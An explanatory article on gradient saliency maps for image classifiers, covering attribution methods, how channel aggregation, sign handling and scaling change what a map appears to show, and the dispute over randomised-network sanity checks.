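# How the display of gradient saliency maps shapes what they seem to show

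## How a gradient becomes a picture

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "gazelle" or "soup bowl". A gradient saliency map is meant to show which parts of the picture that label depended on. To make one, a program calculates how much the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then displays the results as a second picture, often bright specks on black or a heatmap over the original photograph. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to the large networks that were then becoming dominant in image recognition. The maps are also called sensitivity maps or pixel attribution maps. Developers use them to look for faults in a model, and researchers have given them to doctors as an aid to reading retinal photographs. The textbook *Introduction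 to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method in much the same form as in 2013.

Turning a calculated gradient into a picture takes several decisions, which papers discussed little for some years. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), a Google paper on removing visual noise from these maps, was an early exception. Its subsection on plotting remarks that finding the right mapping from the values at a pixel to a colour "turns out to be surprisingly nuanced", and that the choice of mapping can greatly alter the impression a map gives. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is entirely about plotting. It starts from the premise that people see only the visualization, not the numbers underneath, so a poor visualization can undo the benefit of a careful calculation.

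### The class score and its gradient

To a computer, a colour photograph of height $H$ and width $W$ is an array of $H \times W \times 3$ numbers, which give the intensity of red, green and blue at each pixel. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels that makes 150,528 numbers. Call the whole array $x$. From it the classifier computes one number $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ it knows. This number is the class score, and the label is the class with the highest one:

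$$\text{class}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_c \, S_c(x)$$

A final operation, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_k \exp S_k$.

A gradient can start from the score or from the probability, and the choice matters before anybody has drawn anything. Simonyan and colleagues worked with the score. When they generated images typical of a class, they pointed out that a probability can also rise because the scores of the other classes fall. Sundararajan and colleagues explained the probability in their main example, a photograph of a fireboat, and for the same reason: since the probability depends on every score, its explanation covers why the model chose "fireboat" over the other labels. These are answers to two different questions. The two gradients also differ in size. Differentiating the softmax gives

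$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right),$$

and the bracket shrinks towards zero as the classifier approaches certainty, however steep the score itself may be.

What the gradient measures is easiest to see in a model that simply multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There the weight of an input value tells you how strongly the score responds to it. A deep network is nothing like this simple, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear model approximates it:

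$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient, which holds one derivative for every input value. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), changing one value in a cat photograph by the smallest step that an 8-bit image allows lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%. Dividing the change in score by the size of the step gives the approximate derivative. If the change brightens the image and intensities run from 0 to 1, the step is 1/255 and the derivative is about −0.26. Changing every value in turn would take one run of the network per value, plus one for the unchanged image. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all the derivatives in one forward and one backward pass.

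The result is another array of $H \times W \times 3$ numbers, the same shape as the photograph, but its values can't be displayed directly as colours. A derivative is positive if more of that colour at that pixel would raise the score and negative if less of it would, and a screen can't emit a negative amount of red. Unlike intensities, the derivatives have no fixed range, so their largest value may be 0.001 for one image and 40 for the next. The three numbers at a pixel, such as (0.2, −0.1, 0), are also separate sensitivities and don't combine into a colour.

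### Six ways to compute the numbers

The number that a method assigns to an input value, to express its importance for one output, is an attribution. The plain gradient is the simplest attribution method, with the attribution of input value $i$ equal to its derivative:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the intensity itself:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

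Multiplying each input by its gradient was first meant to make maps sharper, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017). A better justification is that in a linear model without a constant term, the products add up to the score, so each product can count as that input's share of the score.

Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the common network operation that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it has done all its climbing by $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, and so is the attribution, though the input plainly made the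 difference. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For photographs, the baseline is often a black image. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The attributions always sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

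SmoothGrad starts from a different complaint, that derivatives can swing sharply between two images which no person could tell apart. It makes $n$ copies of the image, adds random noise $\varepsilon_k$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and averages the maps:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

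Smilkov and colleagues got good results with noise of 10% to 20% of the intensity range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Their formula averages signed derivatives, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues describe removing the signs before averaging. The difference matters because if a derivative is +0.5 in one noisy copy and −0.5 in another, the average is 0 with the signs and 0.5 without them.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU unit that was inactive for this image blocks the signal coming back through it. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also block the signal wherever it is negative. With $h$ for the value going into the ReLU, $R_{\text{in}}$ for the signal arriving from the layer above and $R_{\text{out}}$ for what travels on towards the image,

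$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}[h > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{in}} > 0] \cdot R_{\text{in}}$$

In ordinary backpropagation, an active unit that receives −0.5 would pass on −0.5, but with this method it passes on 0. The image therefore no longer shows a true gradient, as the method's inventors acknowledge. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, notes that the resulting map has many more zeros than the gradient would. In effect, some of the handling of positive and negative values happens inside the method, so someone reading only the plotting code would miss it.

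Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which records where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the derivatives of the score with respect to the last such stack, $A^1, A^2, \dots$, average them over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per grid, and add up the weighted grids, keeping only what is positive:

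$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

In the networks they used, $L$ had 14 by 14 cells. When $L$ is stretched over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16, and interpolation between the blocks produces the soft blobs of a published Grad-CAM heatmap. Grad-CAM is related to the gradient saliency map but is not strictly one, because it uses derivatives with respect to an inner layer rather than the pixels.

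### From the numbers to the display

Whichever method supplied the attributions, somebody still has to turn them into something visible. The usual steps, in the usual order, are these:

1. Combine the channels. Three numbers per pixel must become one, by adding them, by taking the largest in size, or by taking the length of the three-number vector. *There and Back Again* (2020), which studies gradients at inner layers, treats this aggregation as a phase of its own, separate from computing the gradient.
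2. Treat the sign. The options are to show positive values only, negative values only, both in different colours, or just the size. *Expresso-AI* (2026), a system for detecting depression in video, lists all four and shows the last.
3. Scale and clip. The values have to fit the range of brightness on the screen, and a few extreme ones may need capping first. Smilkov and colleagues cap at the 99th percentile, while *Expresso-AI* leaves 2% of the values outside the range.
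4. Smooth or threshold. This covers blurring, filling small holes, deleting stray specks, and dropping everything below a cut-off.
5. Colour. Each value gets a colour from some scale. There is no common code: red marks support for the class in the heatmaps that Ancona and colleagues describe, and evidence against it in those of Sundararajan and colleagues.
6. Overlay. The coloured map goes on top of the photograph, or beside it.

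*CHiQPM* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classification, writes the scaling, the colouring and the overlay of a typical tool as a single formula. For a map $S$ over an image $I$, the display is

$$\beta \cdot \text{ColorMap}\left(\frac{S}{\max S}\right) + (1 - \beta) \cdot I$$

where $\beta$ sets how far the map covers the photograph. The division by $\max S$ is easy to read past. It stretches every map to the full colour range, whether the underlying values were large or tiny.

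Real pipelines do not follow the listed steps exactly. Simonyan and colleagues define their map as the largest absolute derivative across the three channels, which merges the first two steps and makes them part of the definition of a saliency map. Mucsányi and colleagues define the map as a set of numbers between 0 and 1, which makes scaling part of the definition too. "Smoothing" can mean two different operations: SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input before display, while a blur in step 4 mixes neighbouring pixels of a finished map. These choices also matter outside photography. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), a study of heart recordings, switching one set of attributions to absolute values turned its rank correlation negative, to −0.07.

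Multiplication by the image can be treated as part of the method or part of the display. Ancona and colleagues count it as part of the method, because the map then measures how much each input contributed to the score rather than how the score reacts to a small change in the input. Smilkov and colleagues discuss it under visualization techniques, next to absolute values and capping, and show their maps both with and without it. Both views have merit. Integrated gradients requires the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. Without it, the attribution in the one-input example is 0.5, which doesn't match the rise of 1 in the output. Multiplying a plain gradient by the photograph just before plotting is the same arithmetic, but a person may do it only because the result looks crisper. A reader can't tell from the finished picture which reason applied.

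### Why a map may puzzle its reader

In their 2019 paper on displays, Sundararajan and colleagues list three possible reasons why a map might highlight something odd. The model may reach its answer differently from how a person would, the attribution method may misrepresent the model, or the display may misrepresent the attributions.

They have a likely example of the first. One of their maps for a model that grades diabetic eye disease highlighted a small notch in the retinal photograph, which has nothing to do with the disease. They suspect that some makes of camera supplied more of the diseased eyes in the training data, so the notch became a useful clue. Such a map is valuable because it looks wrong. The levelled-off network above is an example of the second, since the plain gradient assigns nothing to its only input. Their fireboat is an example of the third, because the plainest display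 left water jets dark even though they had received attributions.

What a saliency map highlights can depend on the network, the attribution method or the display, and their effects are very hard to tell apart from the picture alone. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. The book may really have affected the score, or Grad-CAM may have been wrong, and there is no known correct attribution to check against. The display is easier to check, because anyone can compare the attributions in memory with what appears on the screen.

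Three standards correspond to these difficulties, and people often use the word "good" for all three without distinguishing them. Faithfulness is how well the attributions reflect what the model computes. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the gradient exactly describes the effect of infinitely small changes to single input values, but hardly anyone wants to know why a network labelled an image as it did compared with an almost identical one. They conclude that no explanation much simpler than the network can be perfectly faithful to it.

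Edward Tufte, a writer on information design, used the term "graphical integrity" for the principle that visual strength should be proportional to value. The principle covers only the step from numbers to picture. In a saliency map, a feature with twice the attribution should look roughly twice as bright; the match is inexact because the eye does not respond linearly to brightness. A display can meet this standard and still mislead. For example, the plain gradient of the levelled-off network is zero, so an accurate picture of it is solid black, which wrongly suggests that no feature matters.

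Plausibility is how well a map matches what a person expects to matter, whether or not the model uses it. Viewers notice it first, which makes it a poor guide to the other two. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who evaluate maps by eye will favour methods that match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely. The same bias can affect how a map is displayed. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that people will ignore an explanation if the picture is cluttered, but also that a picture tuned to show what experts already consider important will only confirm their beliefs and hide the cases where the model relied on something else.

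### A four-pixel example

Real maps have too many pixels to check by hand, so the example below uses an image of four invented pixels. Each pixel has the same intensity in its red, green and blue channels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a separate gradient for each channel.

| Pixel | Gradient, red | Gradient, green | Gradient, blue | Intensity in every channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | −8 | 0 | 1 |
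| B | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| C | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0.5 |
| D | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

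## Combining colour channels and keeping or dropping the sign

Each of the four pixels has three gradients, and a heatmap needs one value per pixel. Write $g_c$ for the gradient in channel $c$. Papers and software libraries use at least five rules for getting from three numbers to one, and the example comes out differently under them:

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | $\max_c \lvert g_c \rvert$ | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
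| Sum of absolute values | $\sum_c \lvert g_c \rvert$ | 16 | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| Euclidean norm | $\sqrt{\sum_c g_c^2}$ | 11.3 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 1 |
| Signed sum | $\sum_c g_c$ | 0 | 9 | −12 | 1 |
| Absolute value of the signed sum | $\lvert \sum_c g_c \rvert$ | 0 | 9 | 12 | 1 |

The largest absolute value, the sum of absolute values and the norm all give the order A, C, B, D, so a reader would conclude that the model depends most on pixel A. A looks twice as bright as C with the largest absolute value, but only a third brighter with the sum. With the absolute value of the signed sum, C is brightest, B is nearly as bright, and A is black, even though A has the two largest gradients in the image. If a display shows positive signed sums in one colour and negative ones in another, a reader will probably take B as evidence for the class, C as evidence against it and A as irrelevant.

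These results are all calculated correctly, but each rule measures a different effect of a small change to the pixel. The signed sum gives the effect of raising red, green and blue together, which brightens the pixel. For A, the gain from red and the loss from green cancel, but making A redder and less green would raise the score at a rate of 16. The sum of absolute values gives this rate, which is the fastest possible rise when every channel may change by the same small amount in either direction. The largest absolute value is the fastest rise when only one channel may change, and the norm is the fastest rise for a fixed distance in colour space. A network that tells ripe tomatoes from unripe ones could easily have gradients like A's at many pixels.

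Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel. *A matter of attitude* (2023), a paper on the signs of gradients, acknowledges that this choice may seem arbitrary but overstates how common it is by calling it the convention in almost all later work. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) credits its plain-gradient map to Simonyan and colleagues but adds up the absolute values instead. *Feature salience* (2026) averages them, which divides the sum by three and leaves the ranking of pixels unchanged. According to the software index ecosyste.ms, the code library that grew out of SmoothGrad has one function for greyscale display, which combines the absolute values of the channels, and another for two-colour display, which combines the signed values.

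Default settings can determine whether a pixel like A is visible. Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods, adds up the channels before applying the user's choice of sign, which is the absolute value by default. Signed attributions, such as those from integrated gradients, are therefore shown as the absolute value of a signed sum, and A vanishes. But Captum's plain-gradient function returns absolute values by default, so the same plotting call adds 8 and 8, and A is the brightest pixel. Comparing the two methods with the default settings also means comparing two channel rules. Xplique, another library, takes the largest absolute value across the channels, according to its documentation page *Saliency Maps*.

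*There and Back Again*, which combines channels at inner layers of a network, describes the signed sum as a vote, but a sum of zero can mean either that the channels cancel or that they are all zero. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, addresses the same problem when adding up evidence from successive blocks of a network. It uses a ratio, the size of the signed sum divided by the sum of the sizes. For the colour channels of pixel A the ratio would be 0/16, or 0, and for the other three pixels it would be 1. *READ* uses the ratio to dim places where contributions from different blocks offset each other, which gives sparser maps. For colour channels, a low ratio might be more useful as a warning that a pixel is dark only because its channels cancel.

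*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) instead keeps the channels separate and draws a map for each one. In its example from a collection of bird photographs, the red, green and blue maps cover different parts of the picture, and strongly coloured plumage tends to get more attribution in its own dominant colour. The combined map shows only that the bird matters. The paper presents these pictures as illustrations, not as evidence of faithfulness. Few people publish separate maps, presumably because three maps per photograph take more work to read.

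### What the sign of a gradient means

The sign of a gradient shows only whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score. Because that change is hypothetical, the sign doesn't show whether the pixel's current value helped the classifier reach its answer.

Smilkov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ball. Suppose a classifier recognises balls partly by their contrast with the background. Brightening a dark ball on a bright background weakens the contrast and lowers the score, so the gradient on the ball is negative. A white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient. In both cases the ball is the evidence for "ball", and the sign depends only on whether the ball is darker or brighter than the background.

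Unlike a gradient, a contribution compares the pixel's actual value with a reference value, or baseline. In a linear model, an input's contribution is its gradient multiplied by its distance from the baseline, $(x_i - x'_i)\,g_i$. Pixel C has an intensity of 0.5 and a summed gradient of −12. With a black baseline, its contribution is (0.5 − 0) × (−12) = −6, which counts against the class. With a white baseline, the same gradient gives (0.5 − 1) × (−12) = +6, which counts in favour. The sign of a contribution therefore depends on the pixel's actual value, but it means little unless you know the baseline. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* also interprets methods such as integrated gradients strictly relative to the baseline.

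Papers sometimes confuse a point's effect on the output with the effect of making that point brighter. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), which examines networks that trace blood vessels in three-dimensional scans, computes plain signed gradients and interprets a negative gradient as a sign that the point lowers the output and pushes the prediction towards "background". Strictly, a negative gradient shows that making the point brighter would do this. The two interpretations may often agree where vessels are always brighter than the tissue around them, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

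Even a feature that raises the target class's score can get a negative attribution if the explanation is about the class's probability rather than its score. Suppose that, without the feature, the target scores 1.9 and its only rival 1.0, which gives the target a probability of 71%. The feature adds 0.1 to the target's score and 1.0 to the rival's. Both now score 2.0, so the target's probability drops to 50% and the feature's attribution is −0.21. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that, in general, a feature that raises the target's score gets a negative attribution if it raises the other classes' scores more, on a suitably weighted average.

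Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, go further and question whether averaged gradients should keep their sign at all. They prove that when gradients are averaged along part of the line from the photograph to the baseline, the sign of the average can depend on how much of the line is covered. For example, if the score rises over the first stretch and falls over the rest, the average can switch from positive to negative as the covered part gets longer, passing through zero, where the pixel drops out of the ranking. They conclude that squared gradients are the better default because squares can't cancel. However, their version of integrated gradients leaves out the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, so the result applies to averaged sensitivities and does not show that the sign is meaningless for contributions that add up to the change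 in score.

### Whether to drop the sign

The main argument for showing absolute values for photographs is that balls, cars and dogs come in every shade, so across a varied collection the sign of the gradient mostly reflects lighting and paint. Smilkov and colleagues report that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers commonly use to test classifiers. They judged this by eye, and they offer the variation in shade only as a possible explanation. Simonyan and colleagues had a simpler reason for using the gradient's size. It indicates which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and the direction of the change doesn't matter for that purpose.

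Some studies test only whether a map finds the relevant regions, not whether those regions raise or lower the prediction. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) compares attribution maps with masks that mark where the relevant signal lies in a brain scan. The masks record only presence, so the study takes absolute values to capture influences in either direction. That seems right for this comparison, but a doctor who wants to know whether a region made the brain look older or younger would need the sign.

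The standard counterexample is MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits that are always white on black. Smilkov and colleagues accept that a positive gradient indicates support for the class in these images, because more white means more of the digit's stroke. A negative gradient is also informative. If the classifier predicts "3", brightening the gaps on the left would turn the digit into an 8, so the gradients there should be negative. An absolute-value display would make the strokes and the gaps equally bright.

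Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value maps out of their comparison of methods because such maps hide the difference between positive and negative evidence. This is compatible with the ball argument, which is about plain gradients. The gradient-based methods that Ancona and colleagues compared all multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so their signs are signs of contributions. On the evidence so far, a reasonable default is to drop the sign of a plain gradient on photographs and keep the sign of an integrated-gradients attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues, who work with integrated gradients, call it dangerous to ignore the sign, partly because absolute-value maps from two very different networks can look alike.

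Where the sign goes missing also matters for SmoothGrad. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the average of signed gradients over noisy copies is itself an exact gradient, namely that of a smoothed version of the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

The average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Someone who wants an absolute-value display of SmoothGrad can instead average the signed gradients first and then drop the sign, which gives the size of a real gradient.

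### Edges and positive-only maps

Showing both signs clutters the map. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that negative attributions usually sit right beside positive ones, as part of the same feature. In their fireboat example, every negative region had a positive one next to it. They think this happens because networks detect edges. The simplest edge detector subtracts the left pixel from the right, $x_2 - x_1$, so its derivatives are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Both belong to the same edge, so colouring both tells the viewer little more than colouring one.

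They also found occasional features that were negative throughout, which were evidence against the predicted class. Those are worth showing, and no one can know in advance which kind of negative an image will have. They therefore advise showing experts both signs at first and suppressing the negatives only if most prove redundant.

That advice can fail for plain gradients. In the dark-ball photograph, brightening the background beside the ball increases the contrast, so the gradients are positive just outside the ball and negative on it. A map of only the positive gradients would highlight a rim of background and leave the ball black.

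*A matter of attitude* proposes splitting the plain gradient into two pictures, one for each sign:

$$M^{+} = \max_c\, \text{ReLU}(g_c), \qquad M^{-} = \max_c\, \text{ReLU}(-g_c)$$

One reason for the split is that showing signed values on a grey scale makes zero look important. In the four-pixel example the signed sums run from −12 to 9, so pixel A, with a sum of 0, would appear at 57% brightness (a colour scale with a neutral middle avoids this). Oddly, though, the split makes A the brightest pixel in both pictures, with a score of 8 in each. One score comes from the red channel and the other from the green, but the pictures have no colour channels to show this.

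To test the split, *A matter of attitude* turned pixels black in order of their rank on each map and plotted the share of predictions that stayed the same. A smaller area under this curve means that predictions changed sooner. Across six combinations of network and image collection, the area was between 0.23 and 0.49 for the usual absolute-value map and between 0.11 and 0.37 for the positive map. When pixels were turned white instead, the negative map had a similar advantage. The improvement is consistent, but the test favours the positive map. Blackening a pixel with a positive gradient should lower the class score, whereas the absolute-value map also selects pixels with negative gradients, where blackening should raise it. The positive map could therefore do better even if both kinds of pixel mattered equally. The experiment supports interpreting the sign as the effect of brightening or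 darkening a pixel, but it is weaker evidence about which pixels are important. A stricter variant, which kept a positive gradient only where no other class had a larger one, did no better than the simple positive map on any of the six combinations.

Positive-only maps are also common for transformers. These networks divide the image into patches and compute an attention map, a table of how much each patch should draw on every other. Some explanation methods multiply this table by the gradient of the class score and keep only the positive part. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) suggests that they do so because the alternatives gave poor pictures. With absolute gradients, the explanations for "tusker" and "snail" were indistinguishable. With all the signed values, the map did not fully cover the relevant region. This evidence comes from example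 pictures rather than measurements, but failing to distinguish two classes is a serious fault in a map meant to explain one of them.

### When the sign changes the result of a test

Work from 2025 and 2026 has begun to measure the effect of the sign instead of judging it by eye. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a variant of integrated gradients in which all pixels share the sign of each step's change in score. If the score keeps rising along the path, background pixels accumulate positive attribution just as object pixels do. Multiplying each pixel's share by the sign of its own gradient lets contributions cancel out where that sign fluctuates. On six networks, this raised the overlap between the highlighted area and the object from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. Overlap with the object measures plausibility, so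 the result shows that the signed maps look more sensible. A network that relied on the background would score lower even if its map were accurate.

Dropping the sign can also make methods harder to tell apart. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) introduces a new method and ranks pixels both by the size of their attribution and by positive attribution alone. The new method's lead over older ones narrows when the ranking ignores signs, since pixels that count for and against the class are then treated alike. In the study of heart recordings, *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, absolute values gave the best overlap for attributions on the standard twelve-lead recording. Once the researchers had mapped those attributions onto a three-dimensional reconstruction of the heart's activity, scaled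 values did better than absolute or positive-only ones.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained networks on small logic puzzles built from AND, OR and XOR gates, with irrelevant inputs added, so they knew which inputs mattered. A method failed on a puzzle if it scored a necessary input below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. They tested each of 14 methods with negative scores left unchanged, set to zero, and converted to absolute values. Absolute values worked best for integrated gradients, setting negatives to zero worked best for DeepLift, and leaving scores unchanged worked best for Grad-CAM.

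The split between integrated gradients and DeepLift makes it hard to state a general rule. Both methods distribute a change in score relative to a baseline, and Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLift usually approximates integrated gradients well. If such similar methods need different treatment of negative values, the right choice may depend on details of the method and the data that a reader of the finished map can't see. The ranking of treatments may well differ for photographs, but nobody can run the same check there without known correct attributions.

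## Signed and unsigned displays in the dispute over randomised networks

Nobody has a list of the pixels that a network really used in a photograph, so researchers can't check saliency maps against one. They can instead replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, which removes what it learned and reduces its predictions to chance. If its saliency maps still look the same afterwards, they can't depend much on what the network had learned.

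Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported in a short Google workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those from trained networks. Two other Google researchers replied that the result came mostly from ignoring the signs of the attributions. The first group then ran a larger study with and without signs, which showed that both sides were partly right.

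### Randomising a network layer by layer

The cascading form of the parameter randomisation test works from the top of the network down:

1. Compute the map of one image for one class with the trained network.
2. Give the top layer, which produces the class scores, new random weights. Leave every other layer as it was, and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, compute another map, and carry on until no trained weight is left.
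4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and with a similarity measure, and average the measure over many images.

The test in the workshop paper covered Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and two small networks that classify MNIST digits, with 200 images from each collection. It measured the similarity of two maps by Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and correlates the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The treatment of signs can affect this result, because a pixel with an attribution of −8 may come last in a signed ranking and first in a ranking by absolute value.

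Guided Backpropagation maps did not change however much of the network was random, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. For the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation fell at first and then held steady as randomisation moved through the middle of Inception. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that the architecture was responsible, since even an untrained convolutional network picks up low-level structure such as edges. They cited an experiment in which a simple classifier, using only the features of an untrained network, misclassified 2% of MNIST digits.

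### Black pixels and lost signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded to the workshop paper by examining only integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent, and only on MNIST digits. They first noted that, with a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns exactly zero to every black pixel, whatever the network's weights are. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. The workshop paper had ranked pixels by absolute value, so these pixels tie for last place in both the trained network's map and the random network's map. The two rankings therefore agree about most of the image regardless of the weights.

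The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose that a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and that the rest have unrelated positive values. For a large image, the rank correlation is then

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2},$$

which gives 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. Sundararajan and Taly found the effect by simulation. Two random vectors with 784 entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, had a correlation above 0.8 when half of their entries were shared zeros. So the nearly perfect correlations for MNIST in the workshop paper need not mean that the maps resembled each other on the digit itself.

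Keeping the signs removes the effect. The zeros then sit in the middle of each ranking, with positive pixels above them and negative ones below. If the remaining pixels get their signs at random, the expected correlation is zero however many zeros the maps share. Averages over 50 digits followed this pattern:

| Pixels and values in the comparison | Rank correlation once the network is random |
|---|---|
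| All pixels, absolute values | Nearly 1 |
| Non-black pixels, absolute values | About 0.4 |
| All pixels, signed values | 0 |

The correlation of about 0.4 in the middle row is what unrelated weights should produce, so it need not mean that the method is still partly insensitive to the weights. Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's intensity, and the intensities are the same in both maps. To find how much correlation this alone produces, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same images by random vectors and correlated the products. The average was 0.424, close to where the curve for the real networks levelled off.

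Showing positive and negative attributions in separate colours also changed the pictures. The trained network's map of an 8 highlighted whole strokes. In the random networks' maps, the strokes broke up and parts of the digit flipped from positive to negative, which an absolute-value display would hide.

The argument about zeros applies mainly to images like MNIST digits. A photograph of a bird in a tree has few pixels that are exactly black, so shared zeros can't raise its correlation much. Losing the signs, however, can affect any image. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy.

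### The bird that stays visible

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues answered with a larger study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which replaced the workshop paper. They displayed the maps and computed the rank correlation both with absolute values and with signed values. They also added two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch, and the other compares the directions of local edges.

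With the signs kept, the rank correlation for integrated gradients and gradient times input went to zero almost as soon as the top layers of Inception were random. Their curves coincided with the curve for the plain gradient, so on this measure there was nothing to choose between the three methods. By eye there was a large difference. The running example was a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and its outline remained visible in integrated gradients and gradient times input after several blocks of the network had lost their trained weights. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the edge measure also stayed high. (Both methods multiply by the image, which randomising the network leaves untouched.)

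The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed it in every network and image collection. In one example, the Guided Backpropagation map of a network that estimated children's age from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with completely random weights.

A second test still trained the networks, but on images whose labels had been shuffled. The networks memorised the wrong labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, and did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten 0, many attributions from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed sign, but the shape of the digit was still obvious. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive values to most of the stroke. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake maps from such a network for legitimate ones. This applies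 to signed displays too, because someone using a saliency map normally doesn't have a second map to compare it with, as the researchers did, and so may not know that a red patch should be blue.

A random network can also outline an object when nothing multiplies by the image. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of one layer, which slides a single 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

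$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an even stretch of sky, neighbouring positions are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge some are active and some aren't, which gives the gradient a different value there. The edge therefore appears in the map even if $w$ is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, no more firmly than "perhaps", that something similar happens in deep networks.

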